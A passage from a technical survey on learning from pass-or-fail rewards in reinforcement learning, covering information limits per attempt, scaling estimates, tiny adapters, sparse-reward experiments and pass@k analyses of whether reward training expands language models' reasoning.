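The long vector $S$ depends only on the model and on what it did, so the trainer could compute it before anyone marked the attempt. Only the advantage $A$ depends on the mark. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a fixed baseline $b$, the update is either $(1-b)S$ or $-bS$. The mark picks one of two vectors, and that takes at most one bit however long the vectors are. In general,

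$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A),$$

where $R$ is the unknown reward function and $I$ measures how much the update narrows it down.

Someone with the base model, the problems, the training code and all its random seeds would need only the list of marks to recompute the trained model's 8 billion weights. The bits add up over attempts, so a batch of 512 attempts can select among as many as $2^{512}$ different updates.

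The limit applies to policy gradient methods. An algorithm that also trains the model to predict its tools' outputs can learn from those outputs, which may contain far more than one bit of information.

### What scaling data add

If rewards carry so little information, performance might rise slowly as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates the rate from charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Training o1 with 100 times as much computing raised its AIME score from about 33% to 66%. Using 100 times as much computing when it answered questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%. At the training rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much computing. The o3 chart is similar, with a rise from 26% to 88% for a 10,000-fold increase.

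Ord then uses older estimates that 100 times more pretraining helps about as much as 1,000 times more computing at answering time. Matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would therefore take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. This estimate combines an extrapolation from one company's charts of one mathematics competition with a conversion rate from other work, so it could easily be off by a few factors of ten.

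He connected the slow rise to the shortage of information, but a constant shortage has a different effect. Suppose a score follows $a + b\log C$, where $C$ is computing. If only a fraction $\eta$ of the computing yields useful information, the score becomes

$$a + b\log(\eta C) = (a + b\log\eta) + b\log C.$$

The information argument predicts that the whole line moves down with its slope unchanged, but the charts show a lower slope. Ord has since accepted that the argument doesn't quite fit the data.

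A fall in the information per token during training could explain part of the difference in slope between reinforcement learning and pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total computing grows as the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in computing then yields only ten times as many attempts, which halves the slope. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs six tenfold increases in computing where pretraining needs two, a threefold difference in slope, so a factor of 1.5 remains unexplained. Developers could also avoid much of this effect by capping the length of answers.

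Experiments designed to measure scaling show a curve that eventually flattens. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on runs with pass-or-fail rewards and fitted

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $A$ is now the final pass rate, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61, and changing the loss function also raised it by a large margin. The rewards were the same in each case, so the lower ceilings came from the training method and not from the form of the reward. (Whether to divide advantages by the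 standard deviation, a matter of dispute, made little difference.)

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this S-curve with a straight line in $\log C$. Both fitted the first 200 steps of two training runs almost perfectly. When the runs continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code leveled off. The paper also cites Meta's report that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose in a straight line. These results don't settle how far Ord's line extends, since a doubling of compute is far too short a range to test a claim about a factor of 10,000.

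Cheng and colleagues derive both shapes without assuming any shortage of information. In their theory, training follows the exact average gradient, as if each step used unlimited attempts. A simple case shows how training can still be slow. Suppose one parameter $\theta$ sets the pass rate, $p = \sigma(\theta)$. The gradient of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, so $\theta$ changes at that rate and $p$ changes at a rate of $[p(1-p)]^2$. This makes progress about 640 times slower at a pass rate of 1% than at 50%. Slow progress on a scaling chart is therefore poor evidence about how many bits the rewards carry.

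### How small a change is enough

A more direct approach is to restrict how much the model can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds an adapter, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Training changes only the adapter. The adapter's *rank* is the number of columns in $B$, so rank 1 is the smallest possible.

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield at most 320,000 bits, or one per attempt. Earlier work found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the rank-1 adapter, with 3 million parameters, could hold almost 20 times the information that training could supply. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, low-rank adapters eventually fell behind, apparently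 because they had run out of capacity. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a library for training language models, repeats this capacity argument as a reason to use small adapters.

The result fits the one-bit ceiling but tests it only weakly, because the adapter could have stored even ten bits per attempt. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller adapter. They trained a short list of numbers and used fixed random matrices to spread their effect across the whole network. Thirteen such numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The team trained on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematics word problems, with four attempts per problem in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 attempts and at most 90,000 bits of reward.

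In one comparison of training methods, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% on GSM8K before training. With 13 trainable parameters, reinforcement learning raised this to 91% and supervised fine-tuning to 83%. With 120, the scores were 95% and 84%, respectively. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trainable parameters.

In another experiment, Morris and colleagues trained the same model on harder mathematics problems and took the untrained scores from an earlier paper. Its untrained GSM8K score was 88.2% in that comparison, and training 13 parameters raised it to 91.8%. That is a gain of 3.6 points, compared with 15 from the other baseline. Differences in prompts or scoring probably explain the gap between the baselines, in which case part of the 15 points may come from learning to answer in the expected form. The harder benchmarks are better evidence of a real gain. The average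 score over six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion parameters were trained.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the size of the change in bits. They trained a larger adapter on Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning, using 200 steps of 64 prompts with eight attempts each. They then trained a second adapter, with 3,984 numbers, to imitate this teacher token by token, and rounded each number to one of five values. Training the small adapter directly with reinforcement learning produced about 10% less reward in the same number of steps. They did this separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The teachers' rewards were pass-or-fail except for database queries, where a malformed answer received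 −1 instead of 0. Each database-query attempt therefore had three possible rewards and could carry up to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

| Study | Most bits the marks could carry | Size of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 320,000 | 3 million parameters | Same peak accuracy as training all weights |
| Morris and colleagues | 90,000 | 13 parameters, 208 bits | GSM8K score up from 76% to 91% |
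| Zhu and colleagues | 102,400 for each pass-or-fail teacher, about 162,000 for the database teacher | 3,426 to 7,987 bits | 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy |

The table shows only a loose connection between bits received, parameters changed and ability gained. Training all of a model's weights changes billions of numbers, but the marks carry no more information than when the same run changes only 13. A change that takes few bits to write down can still take many attempts to find. The combination of the three-dial padlock from the first section takes 10 bits to write down, but the first try at opening it yields only about 0.011 bits. The small size of the adapters is therefore weak evidence of how many attempts training needs.

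How much ability a few bits can add depends on the base model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Their other results fit this idea. Larger models needed fewer parameters, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. They tested only mathematical tasks, so a task that requires new facts could need a much larger change.

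Small changes have one provable advantage, which is that they can't memorize many answers. In the bound that Zhu and colleagues proved, the main term for the gap between accuracy on training problems and on new ones is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2}{2m}},$$

for an adapter of $C$ bits and $m$ training problems. With 7,726 bits and 456,285 mathematics problems, this is 7.7 percentage points. Over the four domains, the accuracy they could guarantee on new problems of the same kind was 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy.

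The same adapters provide some evidence about Ord's guess on breadth. When Zhu and colleagues tested each adapter on the other three domains, the guaranteed accuracy beat the base model in nine of the twelve cases. The mathematics adapter helped in every other domain, while the database query adapter made performance on mathematics worse. Cheng and colleagues found less consistent effects. Training on the same mathematics problems moved the performance of Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many other tasks. Rewards with few bits can evidently produce skills that transfer, but it is hard to predict which skills will.

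### Why a few bits can be enough

The comparison with pretraining counts all bits equally, but most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any one task, whereas a correct mark is always about the task. Morris and colleagues give this as the reason reinforcement learning does so well with tiny adapters. Features that lead to success correlate with reward, and the effects of irrelevant features cancel out over many attempts.

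A simple model shows how the cancellation works. Suppose an attempt consists of 1,000 random yes-or-no choices, and only choice 7 affects the mark. Training keeps a tally for each option, adding 1 for every option chosen in a pass and subtracting 1 for every option chosen in a failure. At choice 7, the right option's lead over the wrong one grows by 1 with each attempt, reaching 1,000 after 1,000 attempts. At any other choice, the additions and subtractions are random and mostly cancel, so the difference between the options is typically about 32. Choice 7 is therefore easy to identify after 1,000 marks, even though a single mark gives almost no information about which choice mattered.

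Suppose a teacher supplies worked examples and has a habit at each of the 1,000 choices. The examples look equally consistent at every choice, so the learner copies the 999 irrelevant habits along with the one that matters. A large adapter has room for all 1,000 habits, but a very small one doesn't.

The reply is convincing about the value of the bits, but it is easy to overstate. A model can be rewarded for a right answer it reached through faulty reasoning, or penalized for a correct answer in the wrong format. The reward also multiplies the gradient of the whole attempt, so a single update is mostly noise even when the reward is perfectly accurate. A few relevant bits are enough only if the model is already close to the desired behavior, and teaching it a language from scratch this way would take an unreasonable number of attempts.

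The advantage over supervised fine-tuning may also come from the source of the training text, because both comparisons changed the source as well as the training method. Morris and colleagues used solutions from outside the model for their supervised runs, and they note that the results might change with the model's own outputs. Cheng and colleagues took their supervised examples from a larger model.

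Fine-tuning on the model's own successes would separate the two. Sample some attempts, keep those that pass, and train on every token of them. The gradient is

$$\sum_{i:\,r_i = 1} \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = \sum_i r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

which is also the policy gradient for a 0-or-1 reward with no baseline. Although this method computes a loss on every token, it gets no more information about the task than reinforcement learning does, because the model wrote the tokens and the marks only decide which attempts to keep. The irrelevant choices cancel here too, since they vary at random among the successes.

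Policy gradients and fine-tuning differ in how they use rewards. A baseline lets policy gradients make failures less likely as well as successes more likely, and fine-tuning often reuses old attempts that no longer match the current policy. Practitioners commonly report that policy gradients do better, but the reason can't be that their rewards carry more bits. A controlled test would give both methods the same adapter and number of fresh attempts, and vary the baseline and the reuse of old attempts separately.

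## Experiments with agents trained from scratch on known tasks

A small artificial task makes it easier to tell whether a failure to learn comes from the reward, the training method, the network or the number of attempts, because the experimenter knows the best possible score and often the true state at every step. Small tasks also take less computation. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) reports that training a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns by Q-learning, took about 35 seconds on one laptop core in a toy environment and four days of processor time on Atari.

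Results from even a small task can be misleading. Rajan and colleagues raised the share of state sequences that earn a reward, and one DQN agent improved in proportion, which looked like an effect of the reward. The agent came from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), a set of tests designed to examine agents' core abilities. The other agents from that set did not show this effect. The DQN agent explored at a fixed rate, while the others explored less as training went on, so the apparent limit of sparse reward was probably due to an exploration setting.

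### Sparse-reward games

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns no reward until it reaches a key, which requires climbing ladders, jumping onto a pole and avoiding an enemy. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites a DQN agent that still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

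One remedy is to add a reward for novelty. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), a network learns to predict the output that a fixed random network gives for each screen. Its error is larger on unfamiliar screens, so the error can serve as a novelty bonus. An agent that received only this bonus, and no game points, found more than half of the game's rooms. However, adding the bonus changes the reward signal and may change which policy is best.

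Other methods kept the game's reward and changed where the agent explores. In *Go-Explore* (2019), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues had the agent remember the states it had visited, return to a promising one without exploring on the way, and explore from there. Imitation learning then turned its solutions into a reliable policy. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), quadrupled the previous best score on Montezuma's Revenge and beat the average human on Pitfall, another game with very sparse rewards. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* used only reinforcement learning, but started each attempt from a carefully chosen state in a recorded game. The agent could learn from the sparse score once it began close to a reward, so the earlier failures had more to do with exploration than with the score.

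Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and others introduced in 2017, changes the signal instead. Suppose a robot arm should push a puck to point A but pushes it to point B. The attempt gets no reward, but it would have succeeded if the goal had been B, so the algorithm also trains on it with B as the goal. *GCHR* (2025) describes the result as a dense signal from attempts that failed. The early substitute goals are easy, and *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) notes that they tend to move closer to the real goals during training. But the agent still has to reach the real goals by chance, and *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the odds of this fall exponentially with distance. The method also needs a reward rule that works for any goal.

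### Rare rewards and late rewards

A reward can be rare because few action sequences earn it, or it can come long after the actions that earned it. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the literature often confuses the two.

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separated them in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. An agent makes a series of moves and earns a substantial reward only if it ends up close to a target. Let $d$ be its starting distance divided by the effective width of the target, which is larger if the agent explores more. For large $d$, training time is roughly proportional to

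$$\frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}.$$

Training takes more than 100,000 times as long when the agent starts six widths from the target instead of three. The number of moves hardly affects training time. Rewarding only the result mainly adds a later phase, in which the agent already reaches the target and learns to do so with less effort.

If the agent explores widely at first and less as it gets closer, the time grows only with the cube of the distance, and starting six widths away takes less than ten times as long as starting three away. But the best exploration in the model varies the moves only along the line to the target, and an agent that has never found the target wouldn't know where that line is. The equations also describe average updates over a very large number of attempts, so they leave out the noise that other steps add to an outcome reward. That noise is a large part of the outcome reward's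 disadvantage in the proofs about sums.

Delaying rewards seems to impair learning when training is short. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) trained agents for 300,000 steps on a grid where they have to block laser beams for each other. Each agent earned a reward the first time it crossed each beam, and the reward came between zero and four steps later. The number of rewards was the same in every case, but shorter delays led to better policies over 30 runs per setting.

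Molinghen and Lenaerts also found that the frequency of rewards is a poor measure of difficulty. In another small grid, they removed up to four moves that earned nothing, which raised the share of rewarded moves from 3 in 101 to 3 in 97. Random exploration then reached the exit less often, because the remaining routes were harder to find.

*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two rewards for an agent that turns a crystal to a target orientation. One scores the direction and size of every turn, and the other subtracts a point per step. Both give 100 points for reaching the target. Over five runs, the agent learned more slowly with the second, sparser reward but reached the same final performance. The learner's settings can bias such comparisons toward one reward. When *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cut the number of rewards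 per cluster from 20 to 2, the best discount factor rose. A test with one fixed discount factor could therefore make sparse rewards look worse than they are.

### The same reward with a different training method

In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small transformers to reverse ten-token strings, a task from *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026). One reward was the share of correct tokens, a second gave credit only for tokens before the first mistake, and a third was 1 for a perfect string and 0 otherwise. With a vocabulary of two tokens, GRPO reached 99% token accuracy under the first reward but never did under the second. Under the third, it got 50% of strings wrong at the end of training. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the form of the reward limited what GRPO could learn.

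But Kaddour's method, TPO, got only 7% of strings wrong under the third reward, using the same number of attempts and the same standardization of scores as GRPO. TPO uses these scores to calculate how probable each of the eight attempts at a prompt should be relative to the others, and it stops changing the policy once the policy matches those probabilities. GRPO has no such stopping point. In a second comparison the gap was smaller, with error rates of 19% for TPO and 49% for GRPO.

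GRPO's results also depended heavily on its settings. When Kaddour varied only how many times GRPO reused each batch, on strings of eight tokens with 32 attempts per prompt, the final error ranged from 1% to 38%. In one test with a pretrained language model of 1.7 billion parameters, GRPO scored almost zero on a graph-coloring task for 300 steps, while TPO reached about 0.96. But neither method can learn from a group in which every attempt fails, and at the start of training fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct ten-token string.

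### A hidden state that the experimenter knows

In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), Allchin, an independent researcher, studied whether a reward at the end of a task also teaches an agent what it has to keep track of along the way. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it reads symbols. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent picks the next symbol with probability ½, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It receives a reward of 1 if the final count of 1s is even and 0 otherwise.

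Because Allchin knows the automaton, he can calculate the best possible success rate by working backward from the end. With $r$ steps left in state $q$, it is

$$V(q,r) = \tfrac12 \max_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1) + \tfrac12\,\text{mean}_a\, V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1),$$

where $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$. In the parity task, a perfect player always wins when it picks the last symbol and wins half the time when the environment does, so the best success rate is 75%. Random play wins 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the best.

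Allchin also trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the true state from the network's internal activity. The *probe gain* is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Separately, he trained the same kind of network, with about 63,000 parameters, directly on the true states. It identified them perfectly, even in sequences four times as long as those in training. A low probe gain after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't mean that the network is too small.

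The first experiments used A2C, a basic policy gradient method with a learned baseline. On parity, the agent did no better than random play and the probe found almost nothing, which suggested that a reward at the end couldn't teach the state. Before trying PPO, Allchin wrote down two possible explanations, a weak training method and a weak signal, and a test to decide between them. The test varied the method and also how it credited the final reward, either equally to all steps or with a discount for earlier ones. These are averages over five runs, with "mod 3" meaning the task of making a binary number divisible by 3:

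| Method and credit | Parity: share of best score | Parity: probe gain | Mod 3: share of best score | Mod 3: probe gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, equal | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, equal | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

The reward was the same in every row, and switching to PPO made far more difference than changing the credit, so Allchin dropped the claim that sparse reward can't teach the state. For comparison, PPO networks that also trained on the true state reached probe gains of 0.28 on parity and 0.36 on mod 3, so PPO with equal credit learned nearly all of the mod 3 state from reward alone. A2C also solved mod 3 when given five times as much training, with a score of 0.95 and a probe gain of 0.34, but it did no better than random play on parity.

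Parity is hard because it gives no credit for partial progress. An agent that tracks all but one of the random symbols still has only an even chance of picking the right last symbol, the same as an agent that tracks none. Allchin's own candidate explanation is that the final reward stops depending on the agent's early actions, because a single random symbol later on makes even and odd equally likely. He proves that this weakens the learning signal exponentially for a policy that doesn't yet react to later symbols. The proof doesn't show that parity is unlearnable, because a policy that does react can escape this effect.

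### Which states reward failed to teach

Allchin made the divisibility task harder by using larger divisors. The reference was again a network that also trained on the true state. With PPO, reward alone produced 99% of the reference probe gain for 3, between 52% and 61% for 5, 7 and 9, and 31% for 11. For 11, the agent got 0.46 of the best score, and training on the true state added 0.43. The network and PPO could therefore handle the task, but the agent didn't learn the state from the final reward within that amount of training.

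He then tested 153 random automata. In 103 of them, no symbol ever leads from two different states to the same next state. These *permutation automata* never discard information, so the agent has to keep a running count, as it does for parity. By contrast, a machine that records only the last symbol discards everything before it. PPO agents failed the probe, meaning that it achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing, on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the other 50. Permutation structure therefore predicts failure but does not fully explain it.

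These failure rates don't carry over to ordinary tasks, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata that he expected to be hard. He also derived automata from seven real records of processes such as hospital billing and loan applications. None was a permutation automaton, and agents learned all seven. An automaton for checking product barcodes was a permutation automaton, and its probe gain was only 0.03.

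A low score doesn't show whether the agent has learned the state. On a task where the sequence has to end with 1000, the agent got only 41% of the best score, but the probe gain was 0.62, so the problem was in how it chose actions. Agents rarely scored well without learning the state. Of the 106 random automata on which agents failed the probe, they reached 85% of the best score on only two.

### What repaired learning

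One repair was to add a potential-based bonus, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Allchin set the potential to the best possible success rate from each state, which a designer seldom knows. The probe gains rose to 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod 3, close to the reference. The parity result is puzzling because the best possible success rate is 75% from both states until the last symbol. The bonus contains no information about the state before then, so the improvement may come from steadier updates.

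Another repair was to train the network to predict what it would observe. Predicting the ordinary symbols didn't help on parity or mod 3. Allchin then added an extra symbol at each step that identified the current state with some probability and was otherwise noise. On divisibility by 5, the results were:

| Extra symbol | Prediction loss | Share of best score | Probe gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always noise | Yes | 0.50 | 0.14 |
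| Identifies the state 10% of the time | No | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Identifies the state 10% of the time | Yes | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Most of the improvement came from the observations, which PPO could use without a prediction loss. Adding that loss helped more on sequences longer than those in training, where it raised the score from 0.61 to 0.80. Prediction can supplement a sparse reward because it gives the network a target at every step, but the network can learn the state this way only if the observations contain information about it.

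Allchin also tried the tasks on Qwen2.5 language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which had to choose each symbol without writing any reasoning. On divisibility by 5 with eight steps, PPO brought no lasting improvement in three runs. On divisibility by 7, five of six runs came close to the best score and then fell back. These runs can't show whether reward teaches a model to track the running remainder from scratch, because on such short sequences a probe could recover much of it from the models before reinforcement training. The ban on written reasoning also makes the task unusually hard for a language model, which could otherwise write down the remainder after each symbol.

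## Experiments on whether reward training takes a language model beyond its base

Pretraining already gives a language model many abilities, so a higher score after reinforcement learning has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to solve problems that it couldn't solve before, or it may now reliably solve problems that it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers usually try to tell these apart by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem.

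### What pass@k measures

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. If problem $i$ has pass rate $p_i$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. For $N$ problems, the expected result is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

Suppose a test has only two problems, and training changes the pass rates like this:

| Model | Pass rate, problem 1 | Pass rate, problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@256 |
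|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.508 | 0.997 |
| Trained | 0.95 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Pass@1 is the average pass rate, and training nearly doubles it. But from four attempts onward the base model scores higher, because it eventually solves both problems and the trained model solves only one. When two pass@k curves cross like this, training has made the model more reliable on some problems and less reliable on others. If the trained model still scores higher however large $k$ gets, it has probably gained something the base model lacked.

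The word "lacked" is imprecise. A language model gives every possible text some probability unless the sampling rules exclude unlikely tokens, so pass@k approaches 100% for any model as $k$ grows. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore ask only whether a success appears within a stated number of attempts. Sampling also cannot confirm that a pass rate is exactly zero. If the trained model's pass rate on problem 2 were 0.001, there would still be a 77% chance that all 256 attempts failed.

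### Groups in which every attempt fails

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model is therefore least likely to learn from the problems it most needs to learn from.

If a model's pass rate on a problem is $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. For a pass rate of 0.001 and 16 attempts, this is about 1.6%, so only about one group in 63 is useful. DAPO, a common variant of GRPO, skips groups in which all attempts fail or all succeed and samples other problems instead. This avoids wasted updates but does not help the model learn the hardest problems.

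A model can learn to solve a problem that it always fails at first. It uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on easier problems may raise its pass rate on a hard one until the groups of attempts sampled for that problem start to include successes. Experiments have given conflicting results on how often this happens.

### Evidence that the base model sets the limit

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k curves for many pairs of base and reward-trained models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and other pairs on programming and on mathematics problems with images. The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and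 mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO without a KL penalty on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
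| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, the model improved mostly on problems it had already practiced. Pass@1 rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, and pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4 points.

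The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on GSM8K. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 29 problems that it had previously got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but the untrained model could solve all 29 within 64 random samples.

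Yue and colleagues conclude that current training with verifiable rewards makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it new ways to reason. In contrast, they found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed ahead of its base at every $k$. A teacher's solutions can include steps that the student would almost never write, so the student can learn them without first finding them by chance. Wu and colleagues compared DAPO with supervised fine-tuning, using the same base model and set of problems for both. On Minerva, DAPO scored 41% and fine-tuning 36% with one attempt, but with 256 attempts DAPO scored 55% and fine-tuning 67%. The limit on reward training therefore can't come only from what the network is able to represent.

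The claim that training narrows a model's range is less well supported than the claim that it adds little. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, pass@256 on the new competition problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. All six scored slightly higher than the base on MATH500, a set of easier problems. The loss of range, whose causes are a separate question, seems to depend on the algorithm and the length of training.

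### Training for longer on more kinds of problem

One objection to these experiments is that the training was too brief and covered subjects that the base models already knew well. Nvidia's ProRL recipe was an attempt to train for longer and on a wider range of subjects. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a model from the same line. Nvidia started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The team used a small KL penalty, but when progress stalled, they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so the penalty never tied the model permanently to its starting point.

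Average scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model kept putting its answers in the wrong tags. The rewards for puzzles and programming gave partial credit, which for a program was based on the share of tests it passed, so these gains are not evidence about pass-or-fail rewards alone.

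Wu and colleagues tested two ProRL models against their base model on 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, the base model got 12% right with one attempt and a ProRL model got 96%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL got 28% right with one attempt and the base model got 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL got 30% and the base model got 40%.

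Over all the questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that its base never solved, and failed on 175 that its base solved. Chance explains some of these changes, because a model with a very low pass rate may or may not succeed within the allotted attempts, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which supports the idea that training adds more where the base model is weaker. However, the later model also failed on 113 questions outside mathematics that its base solved.

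Gains and losses can also have separate causes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but as training continued, the model stopped solving a growing number of others. When training used only problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This is consistent with the zero-advantage argument. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 85% chance of failing it eight times in a row, so many of these problems would eventually produce a success. Leaving out the easy problems kept the model from practicing what it could already do at the expense of other problems.

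*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows a model's range and then, if it continues long enough, expands it. The data so far give little support for this order. In the run by Yue and colleagues, the range kept narrowing, and Wu and colleagues found two benchmarks on which coverage rose partway through training but ended below its starting level. Longer training seems to help mainly when it adds new kinds of problems or concentrates on hard ones.

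### Lucky guesses

A model can also get the right answer by luck if it has thousands of attempts. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one 64% of the time within 1,024 attempts and 99.97% of the time within 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that with 8,192 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the base model solved 93% of the problems and ProRL solved 83%. Random guessing would have beaten both, so this comparison is poor evidence about reasoning. It may only show that the trained model's wrong answers are less varied.

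Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give an even clearer case. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved everything within 8,192 attempts. They propose *Cover@τ*, the share of problems on which a model's pass rate is at least $\tau$, and prove that

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\; d\tau.$$

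Pass@k is thus a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. At $k = 256$, more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 2%, so pass@256 depends almost entirely on whether a model solves problems occasionally. On variations of five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training data, the base model reached a pass rate of at least 20% on 15% of the problems and at least 80% on 1%. After GRPO, these figures were 23% and 12%. A variant of GRPO designed to preserve exploration reached 34% and 23%.

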